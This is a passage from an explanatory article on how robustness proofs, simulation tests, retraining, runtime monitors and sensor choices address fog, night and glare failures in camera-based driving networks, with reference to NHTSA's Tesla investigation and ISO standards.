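But the certificates cover small changes of any shape, and they measure the size of a change by adding up the squares of the changes to every value. By this measure, even a slight uniform brightening is large. A colour image of that size has about 3.1 million values, so brightening all of them by one step out of 255, which a person would hardly notice, is a change of √3,145,728 / 255, or roughly 7. A pixel with a limit of 1.41 is therefore not guaranteed to keep its label. A shift of 100 steps is a change of about 700. The same calculation works well against an attacker who alters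 a few pixels but badly for a change in light such as a sunrise.

### The same training, a different certificate

Certificates can also vary widely between networks that differ only in their seed, the number that determines the random starting weights and the random order of the training images. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on handwritten digits, changing only the seed, and stopped each at an accuracy of about 99.4%. They ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test images per network, allowing five minutes per image and letting every pixel change by up to a small ε.

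| Networks | Accuracy, standard deviation | ε | Images certified, average | Images certified, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.06 points | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| Digits | 0.06 points | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| Digits | 0.06 points | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Frost on Mars | 0.20 points | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The last row comes from networks that detect frost in images of the Martian surface. At ε = 0.007, the share of images that could be certified differed by up to 83 percentage points between digit networks with almost the same accuracy. The spread is probably largest at this ε because the average certified share is near the middle. At a much smaller ε, nearly all images would pass in every network, and at a much larger one, hardly any would. Some of the variation may also come from the verifier, because an image counts as uncertified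 if verification takes more than five minutes, even if the network is robust.

Le and Cao warn against training many networks and keeping the best. They split the 100 images in half and compared the networks' results on the two halves. The correlation was at least 0.97 for digits but as low as 0.31 for frost, so a seed that did well on the frost images tested might not do well on new ones.

This warning applies to predictions about new images and to claims that one training method is better than another. Le and Cao compared their results with 11 papers on improving certified robustness, none of which reported confidence intervals. The largest improvement in any of them was 9.85 percentage points, less than the highest standard deviation in either experiment. The warning doesn't affect a finished proof, which covers particular weights and images and holds however the developer arrived at them.

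This study did not vary brightness, and certificates for changes described by a single number, as brightness can be, might differ less between seeds than certificates for independent changes to each pixel. Either way, a certificate does not carry over to new weights. A manufacturer that retrains its network on more fog footage has to prove every limit again, and the new network may be harder to certify even if it drives better.

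## Can a proof about images become a claim about driving?

A certificate limits how far a network's steering can move when an image changes. Whether the car stays in its lane also depends on its speed, how long the error lasts and what the camera sees once the car has drifted. Ghalan and colleagues tried to connect the two in September 2026 with small steering networks in CARLA, a driving simulator. They computed a verdict for each network and condition from rendered images and the network's weights, then compared it with what happened when the network drove.

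The experiments used two roads, a highway loop and an urban arterial road with tighter corners. Each road had one network trained on clear images only and another trained on images of clear weather, fog, night and low sun. The networks control only the steering. A separate controller holds the speed at 8.94 metres per second (20 miles per hour), even on the highway.

### Blending two pictures of the same place

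At points along each road, the simulator renders the scene twice from the same camera position, once in clear conditions and once in fog, for example. The disturbance family consists of every blend of the two images:

x(s) = clear + s · (condition − clear), with s from 0 to 1

At s = 0 the image is clear, and at s = 1 the fog is at full strength. A road pixel with value 120 in clear air and 198 in full fog has value 159 at s = 0.5. Since s is the only parameter, a verifier can split its range into short pieces, as it can for brightness. Blending two valid images also keeps every pixel within the valid range, so no clipping is needed.

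The researchers had first tried Koschmieder's law, which has the advantage that its only free parameter, the fog's density, is a physical quantity. In the road area, it matched the simulator's fog with an R² of 0.848, accounting for about 85% of the variation in pixel values. But the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's, so a proof about the formula would not have applied to the simulator's fog. Formulas for night failed in the same way. Even when a formula matches most of the image well, a small mismatch in the pixels that show the lane line can have a large effect on the steering.

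Real photographs didn't work either. One public dataset pairs images taken in bad weather with clear-weather images of the same places, but the paired images come from separate drives, so the viewpoint and the scene also change. The researchers left out rain because the simulator draws it with random variation over time, which a blend of two frames can't represent.

The blends have a weakness of their own. They match the rendered fog exactly at s = 1, but in between they are not thinner fog. If the full fog followed Koschmieder's law with a density of 0.03 per metre, these shares of the contrast would remain:

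| Distance | Full fog | Blend at s = 0.5 | Real fog of half the density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 74% | 87% | 86% |
| 50 m | 22% | 61% | 47% |
| 100 m | 5% | 52% | 22% |

The half-strength blend keeps at least half the contrast at every distance, which no uniform fog does. The difference is small close to the car, where a lane-keeping network probably gets much of its information, but large further ahead.

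### How much steering error fits in a lane?

The simulated lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car is 2.164 metres wide, including its mirrors. When centred, the car has (3.5 − 2.164) / 2 = 0.668 metres of room on each side, so this is the largest cross-track error it can have without leaving the lane.

The formula for sideways drift, v²·δ·T² / (2L), converts this room into a limit on the steering error δ. The wheelbase L is 3.005 metres, and Ghalan and colleagues assume that the error lasts for T = 1.85 seconds. Setting the drift to 0.668 metres and solving for δ gives

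δ = 2 · 3.005 · 0.668 / (8.94² · 1.85²) = 0.0147 radians, or 0.84 degrees

The networks express steering as a fraction of the simulated car's maximum, 70 degrees, so the limit becomes 0.84 / 70 = 0.0120.

All the inputs except T are measurements or settings. T is how long a steering error lasts before the car corrects it or leaves its lane. The researchers chose its value based on the steering bias at which cars began to leave the lane on the highway, and they used the same value for the arterial road. The highway verdicts stay the same across a range of T whose upper end is 1.7 times its lower end.

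### From one frame to a whole lap

The verifier examines one camera position for every eighth steering command, or about every 14 metres. At each position, it bounds how far the network's steering on any blend can differ from its steering on the clear image. The researchers average these differences over the lap and certify the network if the average can't exceed 0.0120 in either direction.

The first criterion used the single worst frame, but it penalised brief, harmless errors. It rejected networks that drove cleanly and ranked two cases in the wrong order.

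The strength s may differ from one position to the next. The largest possible average is then the average of the largest differences at each position, so the verifier can treat each position separately. Testing every combination of just ten strengths at the arterial road's 133 positions would take 10^133 drives. The verifier's calculation takes a few minutes on one graphics processor. It splits the range of s into 16 pieces and uses CROWN's linear bounds on each. With only four pieces, the bound for one case exceeded the limit by 7%.

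As in offline tests, an average can hide a short run of bad steering. Suppose a network steers wrongly by 8.4 degrees, ten times the limit, at three neighbouring positions and perfectly at the other 130. The average is 30 / 133 = 0.23 of the limit, so the network gets its certificate, although the car would use up its lane margin in about 0.6 seconds. Bias to the left on one half of the road can also cancel bias to the right on the other half. The bound on the average is proven, but the researchers infer from it that the car stays in its lane using a rule of thumb that they adjusted to fit observed driving.

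### Sixteen cases

Each network drove three laps in each condition. The table gives the largest cross-track error, for which the limit is 0.67 metres, and the verdict of the proof:

| Network | Condition | Highway, driving | Highway, proof | Arterial, driving | Arterial, proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-trained | Clear | 0.28 m | Certified | 0.42 m | Certified |
| Clear-trained | Fog | 0.40 m | Certified | Left lane | Refused |
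| Clear-trained | Night | Left lane | Refused | Left lane | Refused |
| Clear-trained | Low sun | Left lane | Refused | Left lane | Refused |
| Mixed-trained | Clear | 0.12 m | Certified | 0.40 m | Certified |
| Mixed-trained | Fog | 0.11 m | Certified | 0.59 m | Refused |
| Mixed-trained | Night | 0.26 m | Certified | 0.30 m | Refused |
| Mixed-trained | Low sun | 0.16 m | Certified | 0.67 m | Certified |

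The four certificates for clear conditions are trivial, because the proof measures differences from the clear image and in these cases there are none. Of the other 12 verdicts, 10 match the driving results, including all six on the highway. The mixed-trained network barely passed in low sun on the arterial road.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks from the count, partly because the researchers also used the highway data to set T. Among the mixed-trained networks, they ran the proofs only on those that had already driven successfully in all four conditions, so the driving outcome was uncertain only for the clear-trained networks in fog, at night and in low sun. The proof was right in all six of these cases, but guessing that a network fails in any condition missing from its training would have been right in five, all but highway fog.

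### Did the failures lie between the test cases?

On the arterial road, the clear-trained network's average bias was 0.69 of the steering limit in full-strength fog and 0.37 in full-strength low sun, so it would have passed a check at full strength alone. Across all strengths s, the bias peaked at 1.01 of the limit in fog, at s = 0.41, and at 1.87 in low sun, at s = 0.60. The network left its lane on every lap in both conditions. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failure had always been between the test cases.

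The driving results don't support that conclusion. The laps were in the simulator's own fog and low sun, which correspond to s = 1, where the average bias was within the limit. Nobody drove the car at s = 0.41 or 0.60. The car therefore failed in conditions that met the safety criterion, and a larger bias at some other strength can't explain the failure.

The clear-trained network in low sun on the highway shows the same problem. Its average error stayed within the limit at every individual strength, yet it left its lane. In three of the five driving failures, then, the average at the strength driven was within the limit. The lap average may have diluted a large local error, or the car may have drifted to positions not covered by the proof's images. The refusals were still correct, so the wider family may have served as a useful safety margin for an imperfect criterion.

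The fog result is also borderline. With T = 1.84 seconds instead of 1.85, the worst single fog strength would reach the limit but not clearly exceed it, although the proof might still fail to give a certificate because it lets the strength vary along the road.

### Two clean drives without a certificate

The mixed-trained network drove the arterial road in fog and at night without leaving its lane, but the proof failed in both cases. The researchers found particular sequences of fog or night strengths along the road that take the average bias to 1.18 times the limit in fog and 1.21 times the limit in the other direction at night, so loose bounds do not explain the failures.

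An example with two positions shows how this happens. Suppose the steering bias at position A is 1.8 times the limit when the strength s is 0.4 and 0.2 times the limit when s is 1, while at position B it is 0.2 times the limit when s is 0.4 and 1.6 times the limit when s is 1. If s is the same at both positions, the average bias is 1.0 times the limit for s = 0.4 and 0.9 times the limit for s = 1. If s is 0.4 at A and 1 at B, the average is 1.7 times the limit.

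The simulator applies one strength to the whole road, so no lap could have included such a sequence. Real fog is patchy and street lamps make the light vary along a road, so changes in strength are realistic in principle, but a worst-case choice every 14 metres is not. A family that limited how much s can change between neighbouring positions would be closer to real weather, but the verifier could then no longer treat each position separately.

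### Two simulated roads at 20 miles per hour

At 100 km/h, with the same T, the steering limit would be 0.09 degrees instead of 0.84, so bounds that pass on the simulated highway might be far too wide. The networks also don't control the car's speed, so the proofs leave out slowing down, the safest response to fog.

The verdicts apply to particular weights. The researchers tested 16 more mixed-trained networks, in two sizes with eight seeds each. None passed a stricter driving test, and every network that reached the fog laps failed there. The researchers ruled out network size and image resolution as reasons why fog was harder on the arterial road, which leaves the road itself. Its tightest bends have a radius of 22 to 27 metres, compared with 45 to 63 metres on the highway. A certificate for one road is therefore little evidence about another.

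The images also come from the simulator, and the network may react differently to real fog than to rendered fog.

Other proofs for end-to-end driving networks cover smaller changes. *Verifying robustness of neural networks in vision-based end-to-end autonomous driving* (Bernardeschi, Lami and colleagues, 2025) gives probabilistic guarantees for image changes that a person would not notice. These guarantees are relevant to deliberate attacks, but nightfall changes an image far more.

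### Proofs in which the vehicle moves

Ghalan's method leaves out what the camera would record from a car that has already drifted. To include it, a proof needs a way to produce the image for any position of the vehicle. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, trained a GAN to do this for an aircraft taxiing along a runway. Its generator takes the aircraft's sideways position and heading, plus two free numbers for other variation, and produces an image of 8 by 16 pixels. The proof then works as follows:

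1. Join the generator to the steering network, which gives one network with only four inputs.
2. Divide all positions and headings into 16,384 small cells.
3. For each cell, bound the steering over every position, heading and generated image.
4. Use the equations of motion to find every cell that the aircraft could reach in the next time step.
5. Repeat from those cells until the set stops changing.

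If the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the set of reachable cells shrinks to a small region near the centre line within 16 seconds. No earlier proof in this line of research covers drift in this way, but the guarantee holds only for images the generator can produce.

The proof becomes harder than necessary if the generator produces images that no camera would record, and it omits real situations if the generator can't produce images that a camera would record. To look for such omissions, Katz and colleagues measured the distance from each of their 10,000 training images to the closest image the generator could make. This check can't reveal conditions missing from the training images, which all came from one 200-metre stretch of runway in a flight simulator. The free numbers mainly reproduce changes such as where the dashes of the centre line fall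 in the picture, and the researchers left other weather and times of day to future work.

### A braking car in 10,000 cells

In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) applied the idea to a car that must stop before reaching a stationary vehicle. They divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells. Following cells one step at a time proved nothing, even for a car 60 metres away that was barely moving.

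The reason is rounding. Each cell is 0.6 metres long, and a car in the slowest cells moves at most 1.5 centimetres in a step of 0.05 seconds. But if any part of a cell can cross into the next one, the method counts the whole next cell as reachable. After 99 steps, about five seconds, it therefore counts the obstacle as reachable even for a nearly stationary car. Cai and colleagues reduced this error by joining several steps into one large network, so that rounding happens less often. Joining two steps gave 384 provably safe cells and joining three gave 2,669, but larger combinations took too long.

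Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, finished the same benchmark. They added backward analysis, which starts from a collision and works out which earlier states could lead to it:

| Source of the images | Proof by | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided | Hours on a graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, greyscale | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
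| GAN, greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| World model, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

About 35% of the cells are unsafe, mostly because the car cannot physically stop in time. At the hardest braking in the benchmark, 7.9 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 30 metres per second needs 57 metres to stop. In about 32% of the starting states, no controller could avoid a collision.

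The complete result for greyscale images covers very little variation in light or weather. The GAN uses four numbers to vary everything other than distance, and Cai and colleagues limited each to between −0.01 and 0.01. These numbers have no physical meaning, so nobody can translate the range into a time of day or a density of fog.

Akinwande and colleagues addressed this problem in their colour version. Their world model, a small network that renders the scene, takes inputs for physical quantities such as lighting, so a proof covers a stated range of conditions. On images kept out of training, it scored 0.82 for similarity to the simulator's pictures, where 1 is a perfect match, while a GAN with 130 times as many parameters scored 0.49. The proof lets the conditions change independently at every step, 20 times a second, an even more extreme version of the requirement under which Ghalan's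 mixed-trained network lost two certificates. The images are only 32 by 32 pixels, and the researchers replaced the benchmark's distance-estimating network with a simpler one that was easier to verify but had more than twice the error. They state that no formal guarantee links their rendered images to a real camera.

### Matching the pictures or matching the reaction

Similar pixels can produce different steering, the problem that ruled out Ghalan's fog formula. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore train their image generator partly on the difference between the controller's commands for the generated image and the real one. They also give more weight to the pixels that affect the command most, which they find by covering one patch of the image at a time.

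This makes the generator accurate in the pixels that matter to one controller. If a manufacturer retrains the controller, different pixels may matter, and the generator may need retraining too. Geng and colleagues also removed all free numbers, so each position of the car has exactly one image. Their bounds are 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN, partly because the proof no longer covers variation in light or weather.

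Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, in *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, use a three-dimensional model of a scene instead of a learned generator. They compute a range for each pixel so that the ranges together include every image the camera could take from a given region. The proof holds only for the modelled scene.

### Leaving the images out

Another approach replaces the camera and the network with a table of the network's errors. Boeing's experimental TaxiNet estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway from camera images. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, ran it on 11,108 images and counted how often it confused one range of headings with another. When the aircraft was pointing roughly straight ahead, TaxiNet got the heading right 67.5% of the time and reported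 a turn to one particular side 30.4% of the time. A program combined these rates with simple rules for steering and movement to calculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

The size of the network doesn't affect this calculation, so it could work for networks far too large for CROWN. But the result is a probability, and it depends on the images. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images represent the conditions in which the system will be used and that those conditions don't change. If most of the images show clear days, the probability is little evidence of how the system will perform in fog.

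The model also draws each error independently of the one before, so it could underestimate the steady errors that carry a vehicle off its path. At 30.4% per step, the same heading error would occur three times in a row in only about 3% of cases. If low sun causes the error, however, the error may last as long as the sun stays in view, and the chance of three in a row could be close to 30%.

Perception contracts keep the proof but make it depend on a stated limit on perception errors. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a contract as a simple set of possible outputs that should contain everything the real perception software reports, at least in some range of conditions. As an invented example, a contract for lane keeping might limit the error in estimated position to 0.3 metres when visibility exceeds 100 metres. Engineers would then prove that the car stays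 in its lane for any error the contract allows, and test separately whether the software meets the contract.

The proof is rigorous, but the perception software is too complex for engineers to prove that it meets the contract. According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, researchers check this on recorded data instead. The approach has worked for simple lane keeping, and *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) extends it to landing an aircraft and flying a drone through a series of gates. Its algorithm uses the data and the safety requirement to narrow the contract step by step until it finds conditions under which the proof holds. It can also identify conditions that may make the system unsafe, such as a low sun.

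For a carmaker, such a list of conditions would be a draft of the operational design domain. In the invented example, tests in thicker fog might find position errors of 0.8 metres, more than the 0.668-metre margin in Ghalan's simulated lane. The contract could then cover only visibility of 100 metres or more, and the car would need a reliable way to detect when visibility fell below that.

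## What reduces these failures once they are known?

A developer who knows that a network fails in fog can retrain it, run a monitor that flags unfamiliar images, add sensors that don't depend on daylight, or limit the weather in which the car drives itself.

### Retraining on altered images

Retraining adds altered images to the training data, each labelled with the steering angle the human driver chose for the original, so the network is trained to steer the same way in clear and foggy versions of a scene. Tian and colleagues tried this with Epoch, the least accurate of DeepTest's three networks. They added artificial fog and rain to a recording from the Udacity contest, retrained Epoch on the original training data plus a random 66% of the altered images, and tested it on the rest.

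| Test images | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Fog | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Rain | 0.13 | 0.07 |

Retraining Epoch removed all the extra error that fog had caused and did not increase its error on clear images. But the test was easy. The same Photoshop filters made both the retraining and the test images, and neighbouring frames of a recording are almost identical. Because 66% of the frames were chosen at random for retraining, about 88% of the test frames had at least one immediate neighbour in the retraining set, so Epoch could have done well by memorising that stretch of road.

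The Volkswagen Passat study is a much harder test because the retrained network had to drive in real weather. Lambertenghi and colleagues doubled the training data by adding one altered copy of each image, with a randomly chosen transformation and strength. They then had the original and retrained networks drive the full 450-metre street in turn, three times in each condition.

| Condition | Original network, runs completed | Where its failed runs ended | Retrained network, runs completed |
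|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 42% and 62% of the route | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 43% to 60% | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 13%, 14% and 67% | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 35% to 61% | 3 of 3 |

In the four difficult conditions, the original network completed one run of 12 and the retrained network completed all 12. All three of the original network's runs in glare ended in collisions. A gap that wide is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the runs are too few to show how rare failures have become. A network that failed 63% of the time in glare would still complete three runs in a row about one time in 20. The training drives also came from the same street, and the researchers tested neither fog nor darkness.

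The researchers point out that the altered images did not closely resemble real weather, but they still helped. Crude images may therefore be more useful for training than for testing.

### Weather learned from data

Instead of designing a snow effect by hand, a developer can train a network to produce one. In *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020), Robey and colleagues call such a network a model of natural variation. It takes a clear image x and a short list of numbers δ that sets how the snow looks, and produces a snowy image G(x, δ). Training then looks for the weights that minimise

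average over all images x of [ the largest error on G(x, δ) for any allowed δ ]

In practice, the program tries about ten random values of δ and trains the network on the resulting image with the largest error. If three versions of a snowy sign give errors of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, the network trains on the second.

The researchers used small pictures of traffic signs with five levels of each disturbance. They learned the weather's effects from unlabelled level-2 images and tested on level 5, the heaviest. The comparison networks had an advantage because they trained on level-2 images with the correct labels.

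| Level 5 disturbance | Better of two comparison methods | With learned weather | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 61.8% correct | 70.7% | 8.9 points |
| Haze | 53.4% | 70.1% | 16.7 points |
| Rain | 66.9% | 74.8% | 7.9 points |
| Loss of colour | 78.8% | 89.4% | 10.6 points |

The learned model can also carry over to new objects. The researchers trained it on brightness changes in ten classes of everyday photographs, then used it to train a classifier on 50 other classes. Accuracy on images with altered brightness rose from 26.9% to 53.0%. For fog it rose from 8.7% to 24.6%, but AugMix, which mixes simple edits such as rotations and colour changes, reached 29.1%.

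Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, repeated the traffic-sign tests with five random seeds per method, which is useful because networks can differ a lot between seeds. In the heaviest snow, the learned methods reached about 76%, against less than 70% for ordinary training. In the heaviest rain, the best learned method reached 62.8% when trained on equally heavy rain, against 57.9% for ordinary training. Training on milder rain raised the best result to 70.2%. The reason is unclear, but the heaviest generated rain may have hidden the sign, leaving the network nothing to learn from.

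AugMix reached only 29.7% accuracy in the heaviest rain, about half that of a network trained only on clear images. The researchers replaced AugMix's usual training rule with a simpler one, which may explain part of the gap. Simple edits helped the Passat, but they included raindrops and glare, while AugMix's generic edits include nothing like rain.

Searching step by step for the worst δ makes training take several times more computation, but the network needs no extra computation in the car. For snow, training with one random δ per image did about as well as the search, and any difference was small enough to be due to chance.

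Even the best networks in the retest misread about a quarter of the signs in the heaviest snow. The gap between their confidence and their accuracy averaged about 20 points, the same gap as for a network that is 95% sure of answers that are right 75% of the time. A network's confidence is therefore a poor warning of errors.

### Flagging an unfamiliar image

A runtime monitor checks the network while the car is driving. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, 2019) describes one called SelfOracle, which measures how unfamiliar each image is. Like the validators that Riccio and Tonella tested, it uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image and rebuilds it. The autoencoder is trained on normal driving, so it rebuilds unfamiliar scenes badly. SelfOracle measures this with the reconstruction error, which is the average squared difference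 between the original and rebuilt pixel values.

To choose a threshold, the researchers fit a gamma distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail, to the errors from normal driving. In their example, the average error is 0.038, and the threshold is about 0.065 if the tester accepts alarms on 1% of normal images, or about 0.056 for 5%. SelfOracle averages the error over several frames before comparing it with the threshold, so one odd frame doesn't set off an alarm.

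They tested SelfOracle on drives by three steering networks in a simulator, with changing daylight, rain, snow and fog. They report that it predicted 77% of collisions and road departures, up to six seconds ahead, with false alarms in 1% of normal driving. The detailed results for the DAVE-2 network, with one type of autoencoder, are less favourable:

| False-alarm rate the threshold aimed for | Failures predicted | False alarms in unfamiliar conditions | False alarms in normal conditions |
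|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 149 of 196 (76%) | 13.4% | 4.2% |
| 1% | 107 of 196 (55%) | 5.8% | 0.3% |

Each rate is a percentage of periods lasting about three seconds, so 13.4% means up to two or three false alarms a minute in unfamiliar light or weather. Two thirds of all alarms in those conditions were false. Some false alarms may still have been useful, because a car that happened to stay on the road in thick fog should probably have slowed down anyway.

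An alarm counted as a correct prediction only if it came more than four seconds before the failure. The simulated cars drove at no more than 48 km/h, at which a car covers 53 metres in four seconds. A driver who reacts within one second needs 51 metres to stop on a wet road, so a four-second warning is just long enough. At 105 km/h, even a six-second warning is too short, because the car covers 175 metres in that time and needs 206 to stop. A driver who takes eight seconds to respond, the longest time that Vassilev and colleagues cite, would respond too late at either speed.

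The evaluation also used recordings of the simulated drives, so no alarm slowed a car. An unfamiliar image is not necessarily dangerous, and SelfOracle would probably miss a failure in conditions that are well represented in the training data. If a developer adds foggy images to that data and retrains the autoencoder, fog will set off fewer alarms, but this is an improvement only if the steering network can now handle fog.

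Another monitor, MarMot, checks whether the network's outputs are consistent across controlled variations of the same input, according to Lambertenghi and colleagues. A car could, for instance, brighten each frame slightly and raise an alarm if the steering angle moves from 2 degrees to 5. This applies a metamorphic relation while driving. Unlike the explanation monitor suggested for Alpamayo R1, it doesn't need a clear picture of the same moment. It does require extra runs of the network on every frame, and like other metamorphic relations, it misses errors that are the same in every variation.

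A monitor's value also depends on what happens after detection. NHTSA is investigating late or missing warnings in Teslas and has asked the company how long the system takes to detect haze once it comes into view, to decide after detection whether to stay engaged, to alert the driver after detection, and to disengage after the alert. If detection took two seconds and the alert one more, a car at 105 km/h would travel its full dry-road stopping distance before the driver had any warning.

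### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar?

Tesla announced in May 2021 that it would drop the front radar from the Model 3 and Model Y, and it later switched off the radar in older cars. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* (2026) quotes Elon Musk, who wrote that vision had become so good that "radar actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio), and that cameras and neural networks are the way to a general solution because humans drive with eyes and a brain. Musk has also argued that sensors that contradict each other are more dangerous than a single sensor, according to *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), a Chinese article labelled as AI-generated.

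The argument about conflicting sensors has some force. Radar can produce stray reflections and misidentify objects, as Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* (2026) notes, so the software needs a rule for disagreements. The following numbers are invented, and they assume that the two sensors fail independently:

| Rule in fog | Hazards missed | Needless braking per 10,000 km |
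|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 30% | 1 |
| Radar alone | 5% | 4 |
| Brake if either detects a hazard | 1.5% | 5 |
| Brake only if both detect it | 33.5% | Almost 0 |

Adding radar makes the car brake needlessly five times as often under one rule and miss slightly more hazards under the other. A better rule would rely mostly on the camera in clear air and on radar when a monitor detects fog. These drawbacks are therefore a reason to combine the sensors carefully and only weakly support removing one.

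The comparison with humans shows that vision can be enough for driving when a human brain processes it, but not that today's software is good enough. People also slow down in fog and still crash in it. Jalopnik asks why a carmaker would forgo technology that perceives more than a person can. Musk's own view may have been less absolute. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026) reports second-hand, from Electrek, that Musk conceded in private messages that high-resolution radar plus vision would beat vision alone, but held that no good enough radar was available.

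Fog barely scatters automotive radar waves because they are about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the width of a typical fog droplet. Lidar uses near-infrared light, which fog scatters much as it does visible light, and each pulse crosses the fog twice. With the fog density of 0.03 per metre used earlier, an object 50 metres away keeps 22% of its contrast for a camera, while a lidar pulse returns with e^(−3), or 5%, of the energy it would have in clear air. Lidar partly makes up for this loss because its detector measures when a pulse returns and can pick out weak echoes. Droplets near the car also reflect light and create false points in the lidar data.

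In darkness, radar and lidar, as active sensors, have a clear advantage over cameras.

The conditions that trouble Tesla's cameras can also affect lidar, although Jalopnik claims they have little effect on it or on radar. On the Passat, simplified lidar rain made the car fail at all three strengths, as did the simplified fog. Simulated strong sunlight, which adds spurious points, caused collisions at the two higher strengths.

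However, these results probably overstate the problem. In Lambertenghi and colleagues' offline tests, the simplified fog left 77% of objects detectable on average, whereas two more detailed fog models left 88% and 95%. The detailed models were too slow to run while driving, so the driving tests used only the simplified, harsher fog. The driving system also relied on lidar, without cameras or radar, to avoid obstacles, so the tests don't show how a car with all three sensors would perform.

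Radar can't detect painted lines or the colour of a traffic light. In several crashes NHTSA reviewed, the cameras had lost a car ahead in haze. Radar could help in that situation, but not with keeping to a lane whose markings have disappeared.

Adding sensors helps future cars more than those already on the road. Jalopnik notes that a recall could in theory switch the radar back on in older Teslas, but cars built without radar would have to rely on a software update that warns the driver earlier.

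### Driving more slowly, or not at all

A car can compensate for a shorter view by slowing down until it can stop within the distance at which it detects obstacles. The stopping-distance formula from Vassilev and colleagues, solved for speed, gives these limits:

| Distance at which the car detects an obstacle | Dry road, 1-second reaction | Wet road, 1-second reaction | Wet road, 8-second reaction |
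|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 113 km/h | 71 km/h | 36 km/h |
| 50 m | 74 km/h | 48 km/h | 20 km/h |
| 25 m | 47 km/h | 32 km/h | 10 km/h |

The last column applies if the car relies on a driver who needs eight seconds to take over. On a wet road where the system detects obstacles at 50 metres, the safe speed is then 20 km/h, far slower than most drivers would accept. If the car brakes by itself, it can safely drive more than twice as fast, provided it detects the obstacle at all.

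The relevant distance is how far away the software can detect an object, which can be much shorter than the meteorological visibility, so a maker has to measure it in each condition. NHTSA has asked Tesla for these distances and also wants to know about any braking or slowing that FSD does before it disengages. Tesla released FSD version 15 in November 2026. 试驾备忘录 reports that this version adjusts its speed in bad weather but gives no measurements.

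Slowing down also reduces steering drift, because a car at half the speed drifts a quarter as far in the same time. But a car doing 30 km/h on a foggy motorway is a hazard to the traffic behind it, and the method fails if the software overestimates how far it can detect obstacles.

Instead of improving perception, a developer can keep the system from driving in conditions that tests have shown to be dangerous, such as low sun on a particular road. A robotaxi operator can keep its fleet parked when the forecast is bad. The maker of a privately owned car can make the system unavailable in fog, but the owner may then drive through it manually, possibly no more safely.

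A forecast isn't always enough, because fog can form after a trip has begun. A supervised car can hand over to its driver, with the delays described above. A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so it has to reach a safe place to stop using the same sensors that the fog has degraded. Its operator therefore needs to set the weather limit with enough margin for the car to keep driving for a few minutes after conditions cross it.

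## What do standards and regulators require for light and weather?

A robotaxi operator can set its own weather limits, for example by parking its fleet in fog, but it is also subject to outside rules. Carmakers can follow voluntary engineering standards, and most want good marks from consumer test programmes, but only the law, which they must obey wherever they sell, can keep a car off the market.

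### Engineering standards

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, meaning hazards caused by malfunctions in a car's electronics. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in the relevant situation and how easily the driver could prevent harm. Together, the ratings give a level from A to D, with D the strictest. Unwanted steering at motorway speed gets level D because it can kill, could happen on any trip and leaves the driver little time to react.

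At its strictest levels, ISO 26262 recommends formal verification, a mathematical proof about a piece of software, as one of several methods. It also recommends measuring how much of the code the tests run. Both recommendations suit software that programmers write line by line. DeepXplore's experiments showed that ten images can be enough to meet a code-coverage target for a neural network. Ghalan and colleagues add that the standard assigns safety requirements to components whose failure modes engineers can list, which nobody can do for an end-to-end model.

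ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that can arise even when a driving system works as designed. For example, a low sun can clip the lane line and the road to the same pixel value without any fault in the camera, computer or network. The standard calls a circumstance that sets off dangerous behaviour in a working system a triggering condition, and glare and fog are typical examples. Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then try to shrink both the known and the unknown hazardous groups. A tool like DeepTest can help move a scenario from the unknown group to the known one, provided its images are valid. The carmaker chooses its own criteria for how much risk may remain and has to justify them.

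ISO 34503 gives engineers a common vocabulary for describing an operational design domain, covering roads, weather, light, airborne particles such as fog and dust, and other traffic. Using this vocabulary, Ghalan and colleagues treat their simulated highway and arterial road as two separate domains. A carmaker can also use it to state clearly that its system works in fog only when visibility exceeds 100 metres, but the standard does not determine whether 100 metres is enough.

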